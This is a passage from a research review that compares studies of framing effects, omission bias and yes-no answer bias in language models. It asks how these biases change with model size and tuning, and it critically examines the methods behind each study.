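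Even the significant estimates are less certain than they look. Each regression on preferences uses 4,800 responses, but these come from eight models answering six questions. Bini and colleagues adjust their standard errors because answers to the same question may be similar, but standard errors adjusted this way tend to be too small when there are only six questions.

They found the same split in two financial experiments, using the six models that could read charts. In the first, the models forecast the next values in a random series. The larger ones judged more accurately how long past movements would persist, but they lost this advantage when forecasting five steps ahead, where they overestimated persistence as people do. In the second, the models chose how much to invest in stocks after seeing price charts, and the larger ones were influenced more by visually striking price movements,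 as human investors are.

### Problems with the comparison

Putting both versions in one prompt makes the result hard to compare with human experiments like the disease problem, in which each student saw only one version. By the time a model answers the loss version, it has read the gain version and written its choice and an explanation. This could shrink the gap by helping the model notice that the two versions are equivalent. It could also help the model recognise a famous textbook pair and give the well-known answers.

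A second difficulty is that the prompt always lists the gamble as option A and the sure amount as option B, so a model that always answered "B" would count as perfectly rational on this question. Llama 3 70B doesn't always answer "B", since its human-like answers about waiting a day for $10 require choosing A and then B. A smaller or older model might, and better comprehension alone would then look like an emerging bias.

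The size comparison depends on guesses about the models. Bini and colleagues mark their figures for the large and smaller models as unofficial, except in Meta's family, and they have none for GPT-4o. They treat GPT-4o as a smaller version of GPT-4, though it came out a year later and scored slightly higher on MMLU, a widely used knowledge test (88.7 against 86.5).

Comparisons between generations also mix in differences in size. Bini and colleagues describe the older models as similar in scale to the large ones, but they estimate that GPT-4 is almost six times the size of GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus five times the size of Claude 2, and Gemini 1.5 Pro ten times the size of Gemini 1.0 Pro. Only the two Llama models match, at 70 billion parameters each. But they differ in more than tuning, because Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) and Llama 2 on about 2 trillion.

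All the preference questions concern money or small purchases, not lives. None compares harm caused by acting with harm caused by not acting, so the results can't show whether omission bias changes with model size.

Bini and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that preference tuning makes newer models' preferences more human-like and that more data and computing power help these models answer belief questions correctly.

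Researchers tested whether knowing about the biases helps models avoid them. Telling the models to think like a rational investor raised the share of rational answers to preference questions by about 4 points. For the three questions based on prospect theory, they also added a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings and told the models to avoid the mistakes it described. Compared with the investor instruction alone, the share of rational answers fell by 29 points and the share of human-like answers rose by about 20. A model that has read about a bias may therefore be more likely to show it.

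### Studies in which bias falls with size

Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) tested far more models in *The Bias is in the Details* and reached a different conclusion. They gave 45 models multiple-choice questions on eight biases, generated from 220 scenarios that they wrote with psychologists, and collected over 2.8 million responses. Averaged over the eight biases, the share of biased responses ranged from 17.8% to 57.3% across models, and larger models were usually less biased.

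Knipper and colleagues describe their headline figure for size inconsistently. The abstract says that models above 32 billion parameters can reduce bias "in 39.5% of cases", while the conclusion says that they reduce it by up to 39.5%. The number is probably the difference between the best and worst of the 45 models (57.3 − 17.8 = 39.5). The best is o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model whose size is not public, and the worst is Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters. This difference can't isolate the effect of size, and it has no particular connection to 32 billion parameters. Knipper and colleagues report that 56% of the improvement came between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters and that the gains levelled off above that.

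The framing scores by themselves are more informative. Knipper and colleagues report the share of unbiased responses, so the biased share is 100% minus that figure.

| Family | Biased share on framing questions, by billions of parameters |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5: 70%; 1.5: 87%; 3: 65%; 7: 64%; 14: 64%; 32: 40%; 72: 44% |
| Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | 1: 74%; 3: 71%; 8: 59%; 70: 41% |
| Gemma 2 | 2: 71%; 9: 84%; 27: 59% |
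| Gemma 3 | 1: 51%; 4: 68%; 12: 57% |
| Falcon 3 | 3: 53%; 7: 64%; 10: 54% |

In four of the five families, the biased share rises from the smallest model to the next one or two sizes and then falls, much like the errors in Hagendorff and colleagues' reasoning puzzles. Part of the rise may come from the scoring, because Knipper and colleagues count an irrelevant answer as not biased. A very small model that often fails to answer the question therefore scores as less biased. The biased share also peaks at different sizes, from 1.5 billion parameters in Qwen2.5 to 9 billion in Gemma 2, and all the framing questions come from about 30 templates.

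Generation seems to matter as well. Llama 3.3 gave biased answers 30% of the time, compared with 41% for the largest Llama 3.1 model in the table, which also has 70 billion parameters. Gemini 1.5 Flash gave biased answers 68% of the time and its successor, Gemini 2.0 Flash, 32%. GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini had similar rates, 19% and 20.5%.

These questions don't measure the framing gap, however. Knipper and colleagues give the example of a choice between two equally qualified surgeons, one with an 11% mortality rate and the other with an 83% success rate. The biased answer is the second surgeon, because an 11% mortality rate means an 89% success rate. This is attribute framing, but the surgeons' actual success rates differ, so a model that subtracts 11 from 100 will get the question right. Improvement with size may therefore mostly reflect better arithmetic and closer reading. By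 Bini and colleagues' division, the surgeon question belongs with the belief questions, and both research teams find that larger models do better on those.

The scoring is also uncertain because Knipper and colleagues let the models answer freely and used software to work out which option each answer favoured, partly from whether nearby words were positive or negative. A model that picks the better surgeon may well write "mortality" next to its choice, which the software could score as a rejection.

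Their questions on prospect theory are closer to Bini and colleagues' preference questions, and bias again fell as models grew. One example offers a choice between a sure 100 coins and an 80% chance of winning 200 with a 20% chance of losing 50. Taking the sure coins counts as biased. The share of biased answers fell from 62% in the Llama model with 1 billion parameters to 35% in the one with 70 billion.

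Here the gamble is worth 150 coins on average, so a model that calculates average values has a reason to take it. In the gain-loss pair, the gamble and the sure amount have the same average value, so the calculation gives no reason to prefer either. The same is true of the disease problem. Larger models could be better at calculating and still be guided by the wording when the options have the same average value.

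Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, avoided some of these problems. They ran 30,000 tests of 30 biases on 20 models, ranging from 1 billion to over 175 billion parameters. Each test has two versions that differ in the part meant to trigger the bias, and the model sees them in separate requests so it can't compare them. The model reasons freely before choosing, and a second prompt extracts its choice.

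Models answer on a seven-point scale or on a scale from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, so a model can shift its answer without reversing it. In its simplest form, the bias score is the difference between the two answers divided by the larger one. A model that answers 6 to one version and 3 to the other scores 0.5. Because of the division, equal shifts can get different scores. A move from 2 to 1 also scores 0.5, while a move from 7 to 6 scores about 0.14.

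Malberg and colleagues' main finding was that each of the 30 biases, including framing, appeared in at least some of the 20 models. This does not show whether the biases grow or shrink with model size. The scenarios concern managers' decisions, such as whether a drug company should move to the last phase of a clinical trial, and few resemble the moral dilemmas that psychologists use.

### Six recent models on matched scenarios

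Chandramouli and Gernand measured the gap with matched gain and loss versions of four scenarios: a disease outbreak, a threatened reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire. Each scenario puts 600 people, 600 units of equipment, 600 hectares or $600,000 at risk. The safe option saves a third for certain, and the risky option saves either everything or nothing. In two scenarios, the risky option has a one-in-three chance of success. In the other two, that chance is given only as a range from 10% to 50%.

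Before choosing, the models could open up to two, three or four of seven information cards, which described the options' cost, benefits, timing, reliability, worst case, side effects and the people or things affected. In a separate condition, they had no cards. The table gives the safe choices under each wording without cards, then the framing gap at each card limit.

| Model | Safe choices without cards, gain / loss | Gap, no cards | Two cards | Three cards | Four cards |
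|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% / 23% | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 100% / 59% | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% / 38% | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% / 70% | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% / 28% | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% / 5% | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |

Without cards, the three OpenAI models show no steady trend. The gap between gain and loss wording was 60 points for GPT-4o-mini and 41 for the larger GPT-4o, which fits the view that bias shrinks with size, but it was 62 for the newer GPT-4.1. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 both always took the safe option under the gain wording, so their gaps differ only because GPT-4.1 gambled more often under the loss wording.

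Even these differences may depend on how the scenarios are phrased. Chandramouli and Gernand wrote two paraphrases of each original scenario, keeping the numbers and the gain or loss wording the same. Without cards, the gap varied across the three versions by between 7 and 50 points, depending on the model, so the 21-point difference between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 could easily come from phrasing. The six models also differ in training and tuning, and none is a reasoning model. Chandramouli and Gernand report that Ge and colleagues (2026) found reasoning models largely insensitive to gain or loss wording.

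GPT-4.1's measured framing bias depends heavily on the test. It was among the least biased of the 45 models on Knipper and colleagues' framing questions, yet its choices here moved by 62 points when the wording changed. The surgeon question has a correct answer that a capable model can calculate, but that ability doesn't prevent framing bias when the two options are equally good on average.

### What reading more information changed

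Access to cards reduced the gap in 17 of the 18 combinations of model and card limit. The exception was GPT-4o-mini with four cards. But Chandramouli and Gernand had decided in advance to call a gap negligible only if its whole 95% confidence interval lay within 10 points of zero, and only GPT-4.1 with four cards and Qwen3 with two met that standard.

More information did not always narrow the gap. When models went from two cards to four, it grew by 30 points for GPT-4o-mini and by about 8 for Qwen3, but shrank for the other four. A higher limit also changes which cards a model reads, so the number of cards alone may not explain the difference.

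The cards may have reduced the gap without making the models less sensitive to wording. Most of the added details, such as delays, unknown side effects or wider damage from failure, are reasons to avoid the gamble. The models already chose the safe option nearly every time under the gain wording, so these details could narrow the gap by making them choose it more often under the loss wording.

The cards also supply the half of the outcome that the question leaves out. For the outbreak, the benefits card gives the number of people the safe option saves (200), and the worst-case card gives the number not saved (400). Stating both halves removed the framing effect in Druckman's experiment with people and may explain part of the reduction here. With three or four cards allowed, every model opened the worst-case card in at least 90% of its runs. The change of format is another possible cause,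 because a model with cards had to choose which to open before answering, while a model without them answered at once.

Chandramouli and Gernand gave the four original scenarios and the same cards to 198 students. When the students opened at most one card before deciding, they chose the safe option 69% of the time for gains and 49% for losses. When they opened more, there was no clear difference. But the students decided how many cards to open, and they always saw the two gain scenarios first, so differences in interest, topic or fatigue could explain the result.

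The outbreak scenario, the only one in which lives are at stake, kept much of its framing effect even with cards. GPT-4.1 chose the safe option in all 90 runs when it was worded as saving 200 people, but in 66 of 90 when it was worded as 400 people dying. For GPT-4o, the counts were 89 and 59. With the three card limits combined, the gap between the two wordings was about 53 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini, 33 for GPT-4o and 27 for GPT-4.1. In the other scenarios, the gap with cards was 3 points or less for both GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

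That ordering is consistent with the bias shrinking in larger and newer models, but it comes from one scenario that closely resembles the disease problem. Chandramouli and Gernand suggest that the models may have been reacting to the explicit mention of deaths or to a familiar textbook example, but they didn't test which. GPT-4o-mini's results don't fit the first explanation, since under the loss wording it chose the safe option even less often for the reserve fund (19 of 90 runs) than for the outbreak (40).

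## Action and inaction in paired moral dilemmas

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (June 2025) used moral dilemmas to test language models for omission bias in four studies. The first three compared models with people. The fourth compared versions of one Llama model and suggested that tuning was the likely source of the biases.

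### Twenty-two dilemmas for models and people

In Study 1, Cheung and colleagues compared four conversational models (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct) with a representative sample of 285 Americans. They asked the models either to answer as a person would or to advise someone facing the dilemma.

In 13 of the 22 dilemmas, the choice with the best overall result conflicted with a moral rule. Examples included whether to blow the whistle on unethical practices and whether to allow medically assisted suicide. The other nine were collective action problems, such as whether to save water during a drought, in which a person's own interest conflicted with the group's.

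In the moral dilemmas, the models usually endorsed doing nothing, and they preferred inaction more strongly than people did. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that this held whether or not acting meant breaking a moral rule. Respect for rules therefore doesn't explain the preference. Someone who won't lie even to save a life may look biased against acting, but the same person will act when a rule demands it, for example by owning up to a mistake. The models leaned towards inaction in both kinds of case.

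The models were more altruistic than people in the collective action problems, mainly when altruism required no action. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it meant acting. The models also chose it about half the time when it meant acting, but 99.25% of the time when it meant doing nothing. In one problem, staying in a job that you hate but that helps many people is both the altruistic choice and the passive one.

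A lean towards altruism combined with an equally strong lean towards inaction would produce these figures, because the two cancel out when altruism requires acting and reinforce each other when it doesn't. A preference for inaction alone would instead make the models choose the altruistic option less often than people do whenever that option required acting.

### A preference for inaction or a preference for "no"

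In questions like these, a bias toward answering "yes" or "no" can look like an omission bias. Researchers can separate the two by rewording the question so that "yes" and "no" swap meanings while the choice between acting and not acting stays the same.

404 Media gives an example in which you are on an important call when your roommate has a serious problem. The question can be whether you leave the call to help or whether you stay on it instead of helping. Leaving is the action in both wordings, but it means answering "yes" to the first and "no" to the second. In a variant, the call hasn't started and you are already sitting with your roommate, so helping is the passive option. The table shows how three imaginary respondents would answer four such questions.

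| Question | Always wants to help | Always prefers not to act | Always answers "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the call: do you leave to help? | Yes | No | No |
| On the call: do you stay instead of helping? | No | Yes | No |
| With your roommate: do you go to the meeting? | No | No | No |
| With your roommate: do you stay and help? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Times answering "no" | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
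| Times doing nothing | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

The last two rows distinguish the respondents when all four questions are asked. If only the first and third questions are asked, in which "yes" always means acting, the second and third respondents give identical answers.

Cheung and colleagues reworded their dilemmas along these lines in Study 2, which had 474 new participants. The models again showed a stronger omission bias than people. Most of them also leaned towards "no", so their decision or advice flipped when the question was reworded. Study 3, with 491 participants, repeated the test on everyday dilemmas adapted from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Both biases appeared again. Cheung and colleagues preregistered both studies, recording their plans before collecting data.

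For the Reddit dilemmas, 404 Media reports an average difference between "yes" and "no" of 4.6 percentage points in people and 9.8 to 33.7 points in the four models. Cheung and colleagues describe the yes-no bias as one that people don't have. The difference in people was not quite zero, but even the least affected model's was about twice as large.

An earlier preprint of the research, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, reports that GPT-4o was the only model that didn't lean towards "no" in Study 2. The studies tested four chatbots from three makers, so they can show that the biases exist in tuned models, but not whether the biases grow with model size.

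The lean towards "no" also appears outside moral questions. People answering surveys often show acquiescence, a tendency to agree with whatever the question proposes. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models instead lean towards "no", whether that means agreeing or disagreeing. In English, replacing neutral A/B options with "yes" and "no" increased the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. The models tested were already a generation old at the time.

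### The injured deer

Cheung and colleagues used only 13 moral dilemmas, too few to reliably estimate how any one model behaves. In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) built OMIT, a benchmark of 218 paired dilemmas, and used it to compare smaller and larger models from the same families.

In one dilemma, you have hit a deer with your car, and it lies badly injured in the road. A friend travelling with you knows how to kill it humanely. In what Lee and colleagues call the action frame, the friend waits for your decision, and you are asked whether you will have them kill the deer. In the omission frame, the friend is about to kill it, and you are asked whether you will stop them. Answering "no" means doing nothing in both frames, but the deer goes on suffering in the first and dies quickly in the second.

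| Answer, action frame | Answer, omission frame | What happens to the deer | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Suffers in the first, dies quickly in the second | Omission bias |
| Yes | Yes | Dies quickly in the first, suffers in the second | Action bias |
| Yes | No | Dies quickly in both | Frame-consistent |
| No | Yes | Suffers in both | Frame-consistent |

A model that judges killing the deer to be right should answer "yes" and then "no", and one that judges it wrong should answer "no" and then "yes". Lee and colleagues check only whether the model favours the same outcome both times, not whether that outcome is correct. The omission bias rate is the share of dilemmas with two "no" answers, the action bias rate is the share with two "yes" answers, and the frame-consistent rate is the share with one of each.

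Each model received the two frames in separate requests and had to answer "yes" or "no" without giving reasons. Lee and colleagues also tried prompts that asked for reasoning first, and some of these prompts raised omission bias.

### How the dilemmas were made

Lee and colleagues built the pairs from 680 deliberately ambiguous scenarios in MoralChoice, a 2023 collection by Scherrer and colleagues. They had OpenAI's GPT-5 rewrite each scenario as an action frame and an omission frame with the same people and the same two outcomes. The omission frame is always set just before the act happens. For example, a question about repaying an old family debt becomes one about cancelling a bank transfer that will go through the next morning.

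The instructions to GPT-5 said that the person about to act in the omission frame could be a friend, a colleague or an institution, but never the decision-maker's boss. Otherwise a model might say "no" out of deference to authority rather than a preference for inaction.

This gave 657 usable pairs. Lee and colleagues then kept the ones on which moral philosophies disagree, reasoning that hard choices encourage people and models to do nothing. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, answered every pair five times. Each time it followed a different theory:

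- utilitarianism, which seeks the greatest total well-being
- Kant's ethics of universal rules
- virtue ethics, which looks to good character
- care ethics, which looks to relationships and dependency
- contractualism, which looks for a choice that nobody could reasonably reject

A pair stayed in the benchmark only if at least one theory favoured the same outcome in both frames and at least one other theory favoured the opposite outcome in both.

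Across the eight models in the main test, the average omission bias rate was about 0.30 on the 218 pairs that passed this filter and 0.12 on a sample of those left out. A random selection from all 657 pairs gives an average of about 0.17, so the benchmark's rates describe how models respond to contested choices.

### Omission bias by model size

Lee and colleagues could compare size within three families of open models. Each pair of models comes from the same release series.

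| Model | Parameters | Omission bias | Action bias | Frame-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 0.550 | 0.009 | 0.440 |
| Gemma 3 | 27 billion | 0.298 | 0.046 | 0.656 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 0.491 | 0.050 | 0.459 |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 0.110 | 0.046 | 0.844 |
| Qwen3.5 | 9 billion | 0.274 | 0.084 | 0.642 |
| Qwen3.5 | 27 billion | 0.165 | 0.014 | 0.821 |
| Fair coin | none | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

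Omission bias was lower in the larger model of each pair, by 0.252 in Gemma, 0.381 in Llama and 0.109 in Qwen. The Qwen difference is the least certain because the 95% confidence intervals for its two models meet at 0.22, while those for the other two pairs are far apart.

The last row, which isn't part of the benchmark, gives the expected scores of a respondent who tosses a coin for each answer. Such a respondent would answer "no" to both questions a quarter of the time, "yes" to both a quarter of the time, and one of each half the time, for an expected consistency of 0.5. Gemma 12B (0.440) and Llama 8B (0.459) both score lower than that.

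The shortfall is small, though. Gemma 12B was consistent on 96 of the 218 pairs, where coin flips would average 109 and do that badly about one time in twenty. The model wasn't guessing at random, because it answered "no" to 77% of all its questions (an omission-biased pair contains two "no" answers and a consistent pair contains one). Random answers with the same share of "no" would be consistent on only about 35% of pairs, so Gemma 12B did take some account of the outcomes. But its lean towards "no" overrode them in more than half the dilemmas.

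The larger models showed less omission bias because they were more consistent, not because they switched to acting in both frames. In Qwen, omission and action bias both fell while the share of "no" answers barely changed, from about 60% to 58%, which suggests that the larger model was better at working out which outcome each answer leads to. In Llama, the share of "no" answers dropped from 72% to 53%, so the larger model had also lost most of the lean towards "no".

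Bini and colleagues reported the opposite for money gambles and other preference questions, where larger models gave more human-like answers, although that trend was uncertain and relied largely on estimated model sizes. The two groups' results look more alike for Llama, the one model family both tested. Gain and loss wording made no difference to Llama 3 70B's choices, and its successor, Llama 3.1 70B, was the most consistent of the eight models in the main OMIT test.

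To answer a gain-loss pair consistently, a model has to notice that two descriptions match. In OMIT, the frames describe different situations, and the model has to notice that "no" leads to opposite results. Each OMIT frame states what happens after "yes" and after "no", so a model that reads carefully has all the information it needs, whereas the disease problem leaves half of each outcome unstated.

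### Gemini 2.0 Flash and the other closed models

Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest omission bias of the eight models in the main test but ranked third for consistency. It answered "no" twice on only 6.3% of pairs, but it answered "yes" twice on 22.7%, the highest action bias of the eight. In the deer example, answering "yes" twice means telling the friend to go ahead if the friend is waiting and to stop if the friend is about to begin. Gemini 2.0 Flash contradicted itself on 29% of pairs overall, nearly twice as often as Llama 70B at 16%.

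In an appendix, Lee and colleagues tested five more models. The table adds them to the two closed models from the main test.

| Model | Omission bias | Action bias | Frame-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.450 | 0.023 | 0.528 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.063 | 0.227 | 0.710 |
| GPT-4o | 0.060 | 0.087 | 0.853 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.179 | 0.005 | 0.817 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 0.220 | 0.018 | 0.762 |
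| GLM-4.6 | 0.252 | 0.023 | 0.725 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.119 | 0.147 | 0.734 |

GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o fit the size trend if GPT-4o-mini is the smaller model, as its name suggests. Lee and colleagues leave both out of the size comparison because OpenAI doesn't publish their sizes.

Newer models were not less biased. GPT-4o, released in 2024, was the most consistent of the 13 models, ahead of the later Claude Sonnet 4.5, GLM-4.6 and Grok 4.3. Grok 4.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash chose to act in both frames more often than they chose to do nothing in both. The omission bias that Cheung and colleagues found in all their headline comparisons is therefore common but not universal, and developers who try to reduce it could create a bias toward action instead.

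### What OMIT leaves open

Three pairs of models are weak evidence for a trend, and Lee and colleagues say they don't regard the trend as a general scaling law. The larger model in a pair has more parameters, but it may also have had different training data or tuning. Only the Llama pair includes a model with 70 billion parameters.

The benchmark also includes no model smaller than 8 billion parameters. On Knipper and colleagues' framing questions, the biased share mostly rose among the smallest models before it fell. Lee and colleagues' data don't rule out a similar curve for omission bias, in which case OMIT would capture only the falling part. For example, a model with half a billion parameters might answer almost at random and score about 0.25, while a model with 8 billion might score 0.49, so the bias would appear to grow with model size before it shrank.

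The language model that wrote the dilemmas also had to confirm in each reply that the two frames led to the same outcomes. A sensible model would look inconsistent on any pair whose outcomes differ slightly. The five philosophers are one small model playing five roles. No people answered the questions, so the benchmark can't show whether an omission bias of 0.30 is larger or smaller than that of humans.

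OMIT's two frames also change what happens by default, but "yes" always means stepping in, as in the first and third questions about the roommate. A model that always said "no" would therefore get the maximum omission bias score of 1. Cheung and colleagues found that most of their models leaned towards "no", so OMIT's omission bias rate probably includes some of that lean. GPT-4o, the exception in their preprint, also had the lowest omission bias among the 13 models, which may not be a coincidence. Some moral views can also justify answering "no" twice, so "bias" would be too strong a word for part of the rate.

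### "They should" and "they should not"

In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) tested the effect of wording by keeping each situation fixed and changing only whether the model was asked about an action or its negation. For example, a model might be asked whether it agrees that a hospital should override a patient's refusal of treatment, or whether it agrees that the hospital should not.

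They wrote 14 dilemmas in seven domains and gave each to 16 models in four wordings. Two wordings were simple, "They should do this" and "They should not do this." The other two joined the action to a goal, roughly "They should achieve this, even if it means doing that" and "They should not achieve this, if it means doing that." Each model answered each wording 30 times, for 26,880 answers. Eight models, including versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, came from American companies, and four were Chinese. The other four were small open models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, smaller than any in OMIT.

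To compare the wordings, Elkins and Chun counted both agreement with "they should" and disagreement with "they should not" as endorsing the action. Their Negation Sensitivity Index is the highest endorsement rate across the wordings minus the lowest. It runs from 0, where wording makes no difference, to 1, where it reverses the answer completely.

The small models endorsed the action 24% of the time when the statement said "they should" and 77% of the time when it said "they should not". Yet they disagreed with about three-quarters of the statements under both wordings (76% and 77%). Disagreement counted as rejecting the action under the first wording but endorsing it under the second. Endorsement reached 100% in the negated wording that mentioned a goal.

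These models appeared to mostly oppose the actions under the first wording and mostly support them under the second. Elkins and Chun found the larger commercial models steadier for the most part, though several still shifted substantially, and agreement between models fell from 73% under "they should" to 59% under "they should not". The instability didn't shrink when Elkins and Chun turned off the randomness in the models' output, so it isn't random noise.

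The size of the swing is less certain. "They should not" and "they should" are not exact opposites, because someone who thinks the hospital may override the refusal but doesn't have to could reasonably disagree with both. Elkins and Chun checked for this by having people read a sample of responses, and only 1 of 198 took that position. The check also found that counting every answer as either agreement or disagreement overstated real endorsement by 38%, because some responses hedged or declined to take a side. In 13% of the sample, the model's reasoning contradicted its own answer. The readers still judged the instability to be real, but the 77% and 100% figures are upper limits.

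Comparing the small models with the commercial ones gives little evidence about the effect of size alone because, as Elkins and Chun point out, the groups also differ in who made the models and how researchers ran them. They also found that models were nearly twice as sensitive to negation in financial and business dilemmas as in medical ones (an index of 0.63 to 0.65 against 0.36), but they tested only two dilemmas per domain.

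### Why a model says "no"

A model may answer "no" because it rejects the proposal, because it favours the word itself, or because of where the word appears in the prompt. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tried to separate these causes by putting 20 established moral dilemmas to ten recent models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, in 23 configurations with different amounts of reasoning.

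Each dilemma offers one course of action that gives the best overall result and another that follows a moral rule. Huang asked the model separately whether it approved of a course of action and whether it opposed that course, and varied whether "yes" or "no" came first in the prompt. In a further test, Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with the letters A and B, and swapped which letter meant which. If a model still tended to affirm whatever the question proposed, neither the words "yes" and "no" nor their order could be the cause.

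Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking switched off had the largest apparent yes-no bias. With "yes" printed first, it favoured the course with the best result 91 percentage points less often when "yes" stood for that course than when "no" did. Huang attributes 70 of those points to the word and 21 to its position, and found almost no lean towards affirming or rejecting as such. Some of this model's answers are missing, but including them is unlikely to eliminate so large a gap.

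GPT-5.6 Luna, a newer OpenAI model, showed the reverse when it ran without reasoning. Its apparent bias was only 8 points and could have been zero, but with neutral labels it leaned 42 points towards affirming whatever the question proposed. In the yes/no version, a pull towards the word "no" had presumably cancelled this out, so a test that only compared opposite wordings would have missed it. Huang found at least one measurable pull in each of the 23 configurations, and neither a model's size nor its release date predicted the kind or strength of the pull.

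One way around the problem is to let the model answer in its own words and have a second model record which course it chose. Huang tried this with judge models from two companies, which agreed on 99.3% of the answers that both scored. Elkins and Chun are more sceptical, because the judge model they tested turned hedged answers into firm verdicts. Huang gave the judges a separate category for answers with no clear commitment, which may explain why those judges did better.

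Claude Sonnet 4.5 also took the OMIT test, where it answered "no" to both frames on only 18% of pairs and was consistent on the other 82%. A bias towards "no" as strong as the one Huang measured would have produced two "no" answers on almost every pair. The two tests use different dilemmas and may differ in whether the model was thinking before it answered. The questions differ too, since Huang asked whether the model approved of or opposed a course of action, while OMIT's questions are about whether the model will act. A yes-no bias measured with one kind of question may therefore be a poor guide to the bias on the other. At least in this model, the omission bias that OMIT recorded is probably not just a habit of answering "no".

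## The same models before and after tuning

A model's tendency to answer "no" or favour inaction could come from pretraining, the first stage in which it learns to predict text, or from the later tuning that turns it into an assistant. Comparing model generations can't show which, because a newer model usually differs from its predecessor in both. A base model and its tuned version have the same number of parameters and the same pretraining data, so a difference in their behaviour must come from the tuning or from the way researchers had to question the base model.

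A base model that guesses will have bias scores near zero, so tuning will seem to create a bias when it has only taught the model to respond.

### Tuning Llama 3.1 for chat

Cheung and colleagues used this design in their fourth study to find out where omission bias and yes-no bias come from. They compared Meta's Llama 3.1 base model with Meta's own chat-tuned version and with Centaur, a version that researchers had tuned on data from psychology experiments.

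Dolan reports that the chat model showed strong omission and yes-no biases, while the base model and Centaur did not. Centaur makes the result more convincing because it had also been trained further, so it should have shown these biases if any further training brought them out. It had also learned to answer the kinds of questions psychologists ask, so confusion about the format is less likely to explain its low bias than the base model's. People have some omission bias, though, and Centaur's lack of a strong bias doesn't rule out one of human size.

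Maximilian Maier, one of the researchers, told Dolan that trying to align the model with what "the company and its users considered good behavior for a chatbot" had caused the biases. He argued that asking people to rate responses is not enough to catch such problems, and that developers should test systematically for inconsistency. 404 Media quotes the paper's conclusion that the intuitions of laypeople and developers "can be a bad guide to moral AI".

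Preference tuning could also turn a mild human preference into a strong bias in the model. Suppose raters choose a cautious "no" over an equally good "yes" in 55 of 100 comparisons. A model trained to predict their choices will score "no" slightly higher, and a language model trained to maximise that score may then say "no" nearly every time. This would explain why the chat models lean towards inaction more than people do. Cheung and colleagues' comparison doesn't test this explanation, because Meta tuned its chat model on both example responses and preference data, and the comparison can't show which of them produced the biases.

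The study also covers only one model family, and tuning doesn't affect every model in it equally. In Lee and colleagues' OMIT benchmark, the smaller Llama 3.1 model showed a much stronger omission bias than the larger one. If Meta tuned both in much the same way, the strength of the bias depends on something besides tuning.

### Instruction tuning and human-like errors

Researchers had linked tuning to human-like bias before Cheung and colleagues studied moral dilemmas. *Instructed to Bias*, by Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (preprint 2023, journal 2024), reported that instruction-tuned models often showed stronger biases than the base models they came from. The models it tested are now old, and the biases concern gambles and logic rather than moral choices.

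One was the certainty effect, a preference for a sure outcome over an uncertain one of higher value. In Kahneman and Tversky's example, most people prefer a sure $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000. But when both probabilities are divided by four, most prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. This reversal violates expected utility theory, under which dividing both probabilities by the same number doesn't change which option is better.

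The other was belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. People are tempted to accept "All flowers need water; roses need water; so roses are flowers" because the conclusion is true, even though the argument is invalid. They are also tempted to reject valid arguments with false conclusions, such as "Everything with wings can fly; penguins have wings; so penguins can fly."

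*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, a follow-up by Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), reports bias scores before and after tuning for two open models, OLMo-7B from the Allen Institute for AI and T5-11B, an older Google model. The score is the share of answers favouring a given option when the question contains the element that triggers the bias, minus the share when it doesn't. It runs from −1 to 1, and a positive score means the model's answers shifted in the same direction as people's.

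| Bias | OLMo, base | OLMo, tuned | T5, base | T5, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

All three biases grew in T5, while OLMo's results were mixed. Itzhak and colleagues report that OLMo's certainty effect and its belief bias on valid arguments decreased. Both scores did fall, but from about zero to below zero, so tuning gave OLMo biases in the opposite direction to people's.

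The base models' near-zero bias scores may mean very little. On MMLU, a four-option knowledge test where guessing would give 25%, OLMo scored 28.6% before tuning and T5 scored 23.0%. After tuning, they scored about 47% and 55%. Since the base models scored near chance on MMLU, they may well have been guessing on the bias questions too. If so, tuning could have revealed a tendency they already had but couldn't express.

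### Swapping the tuning data

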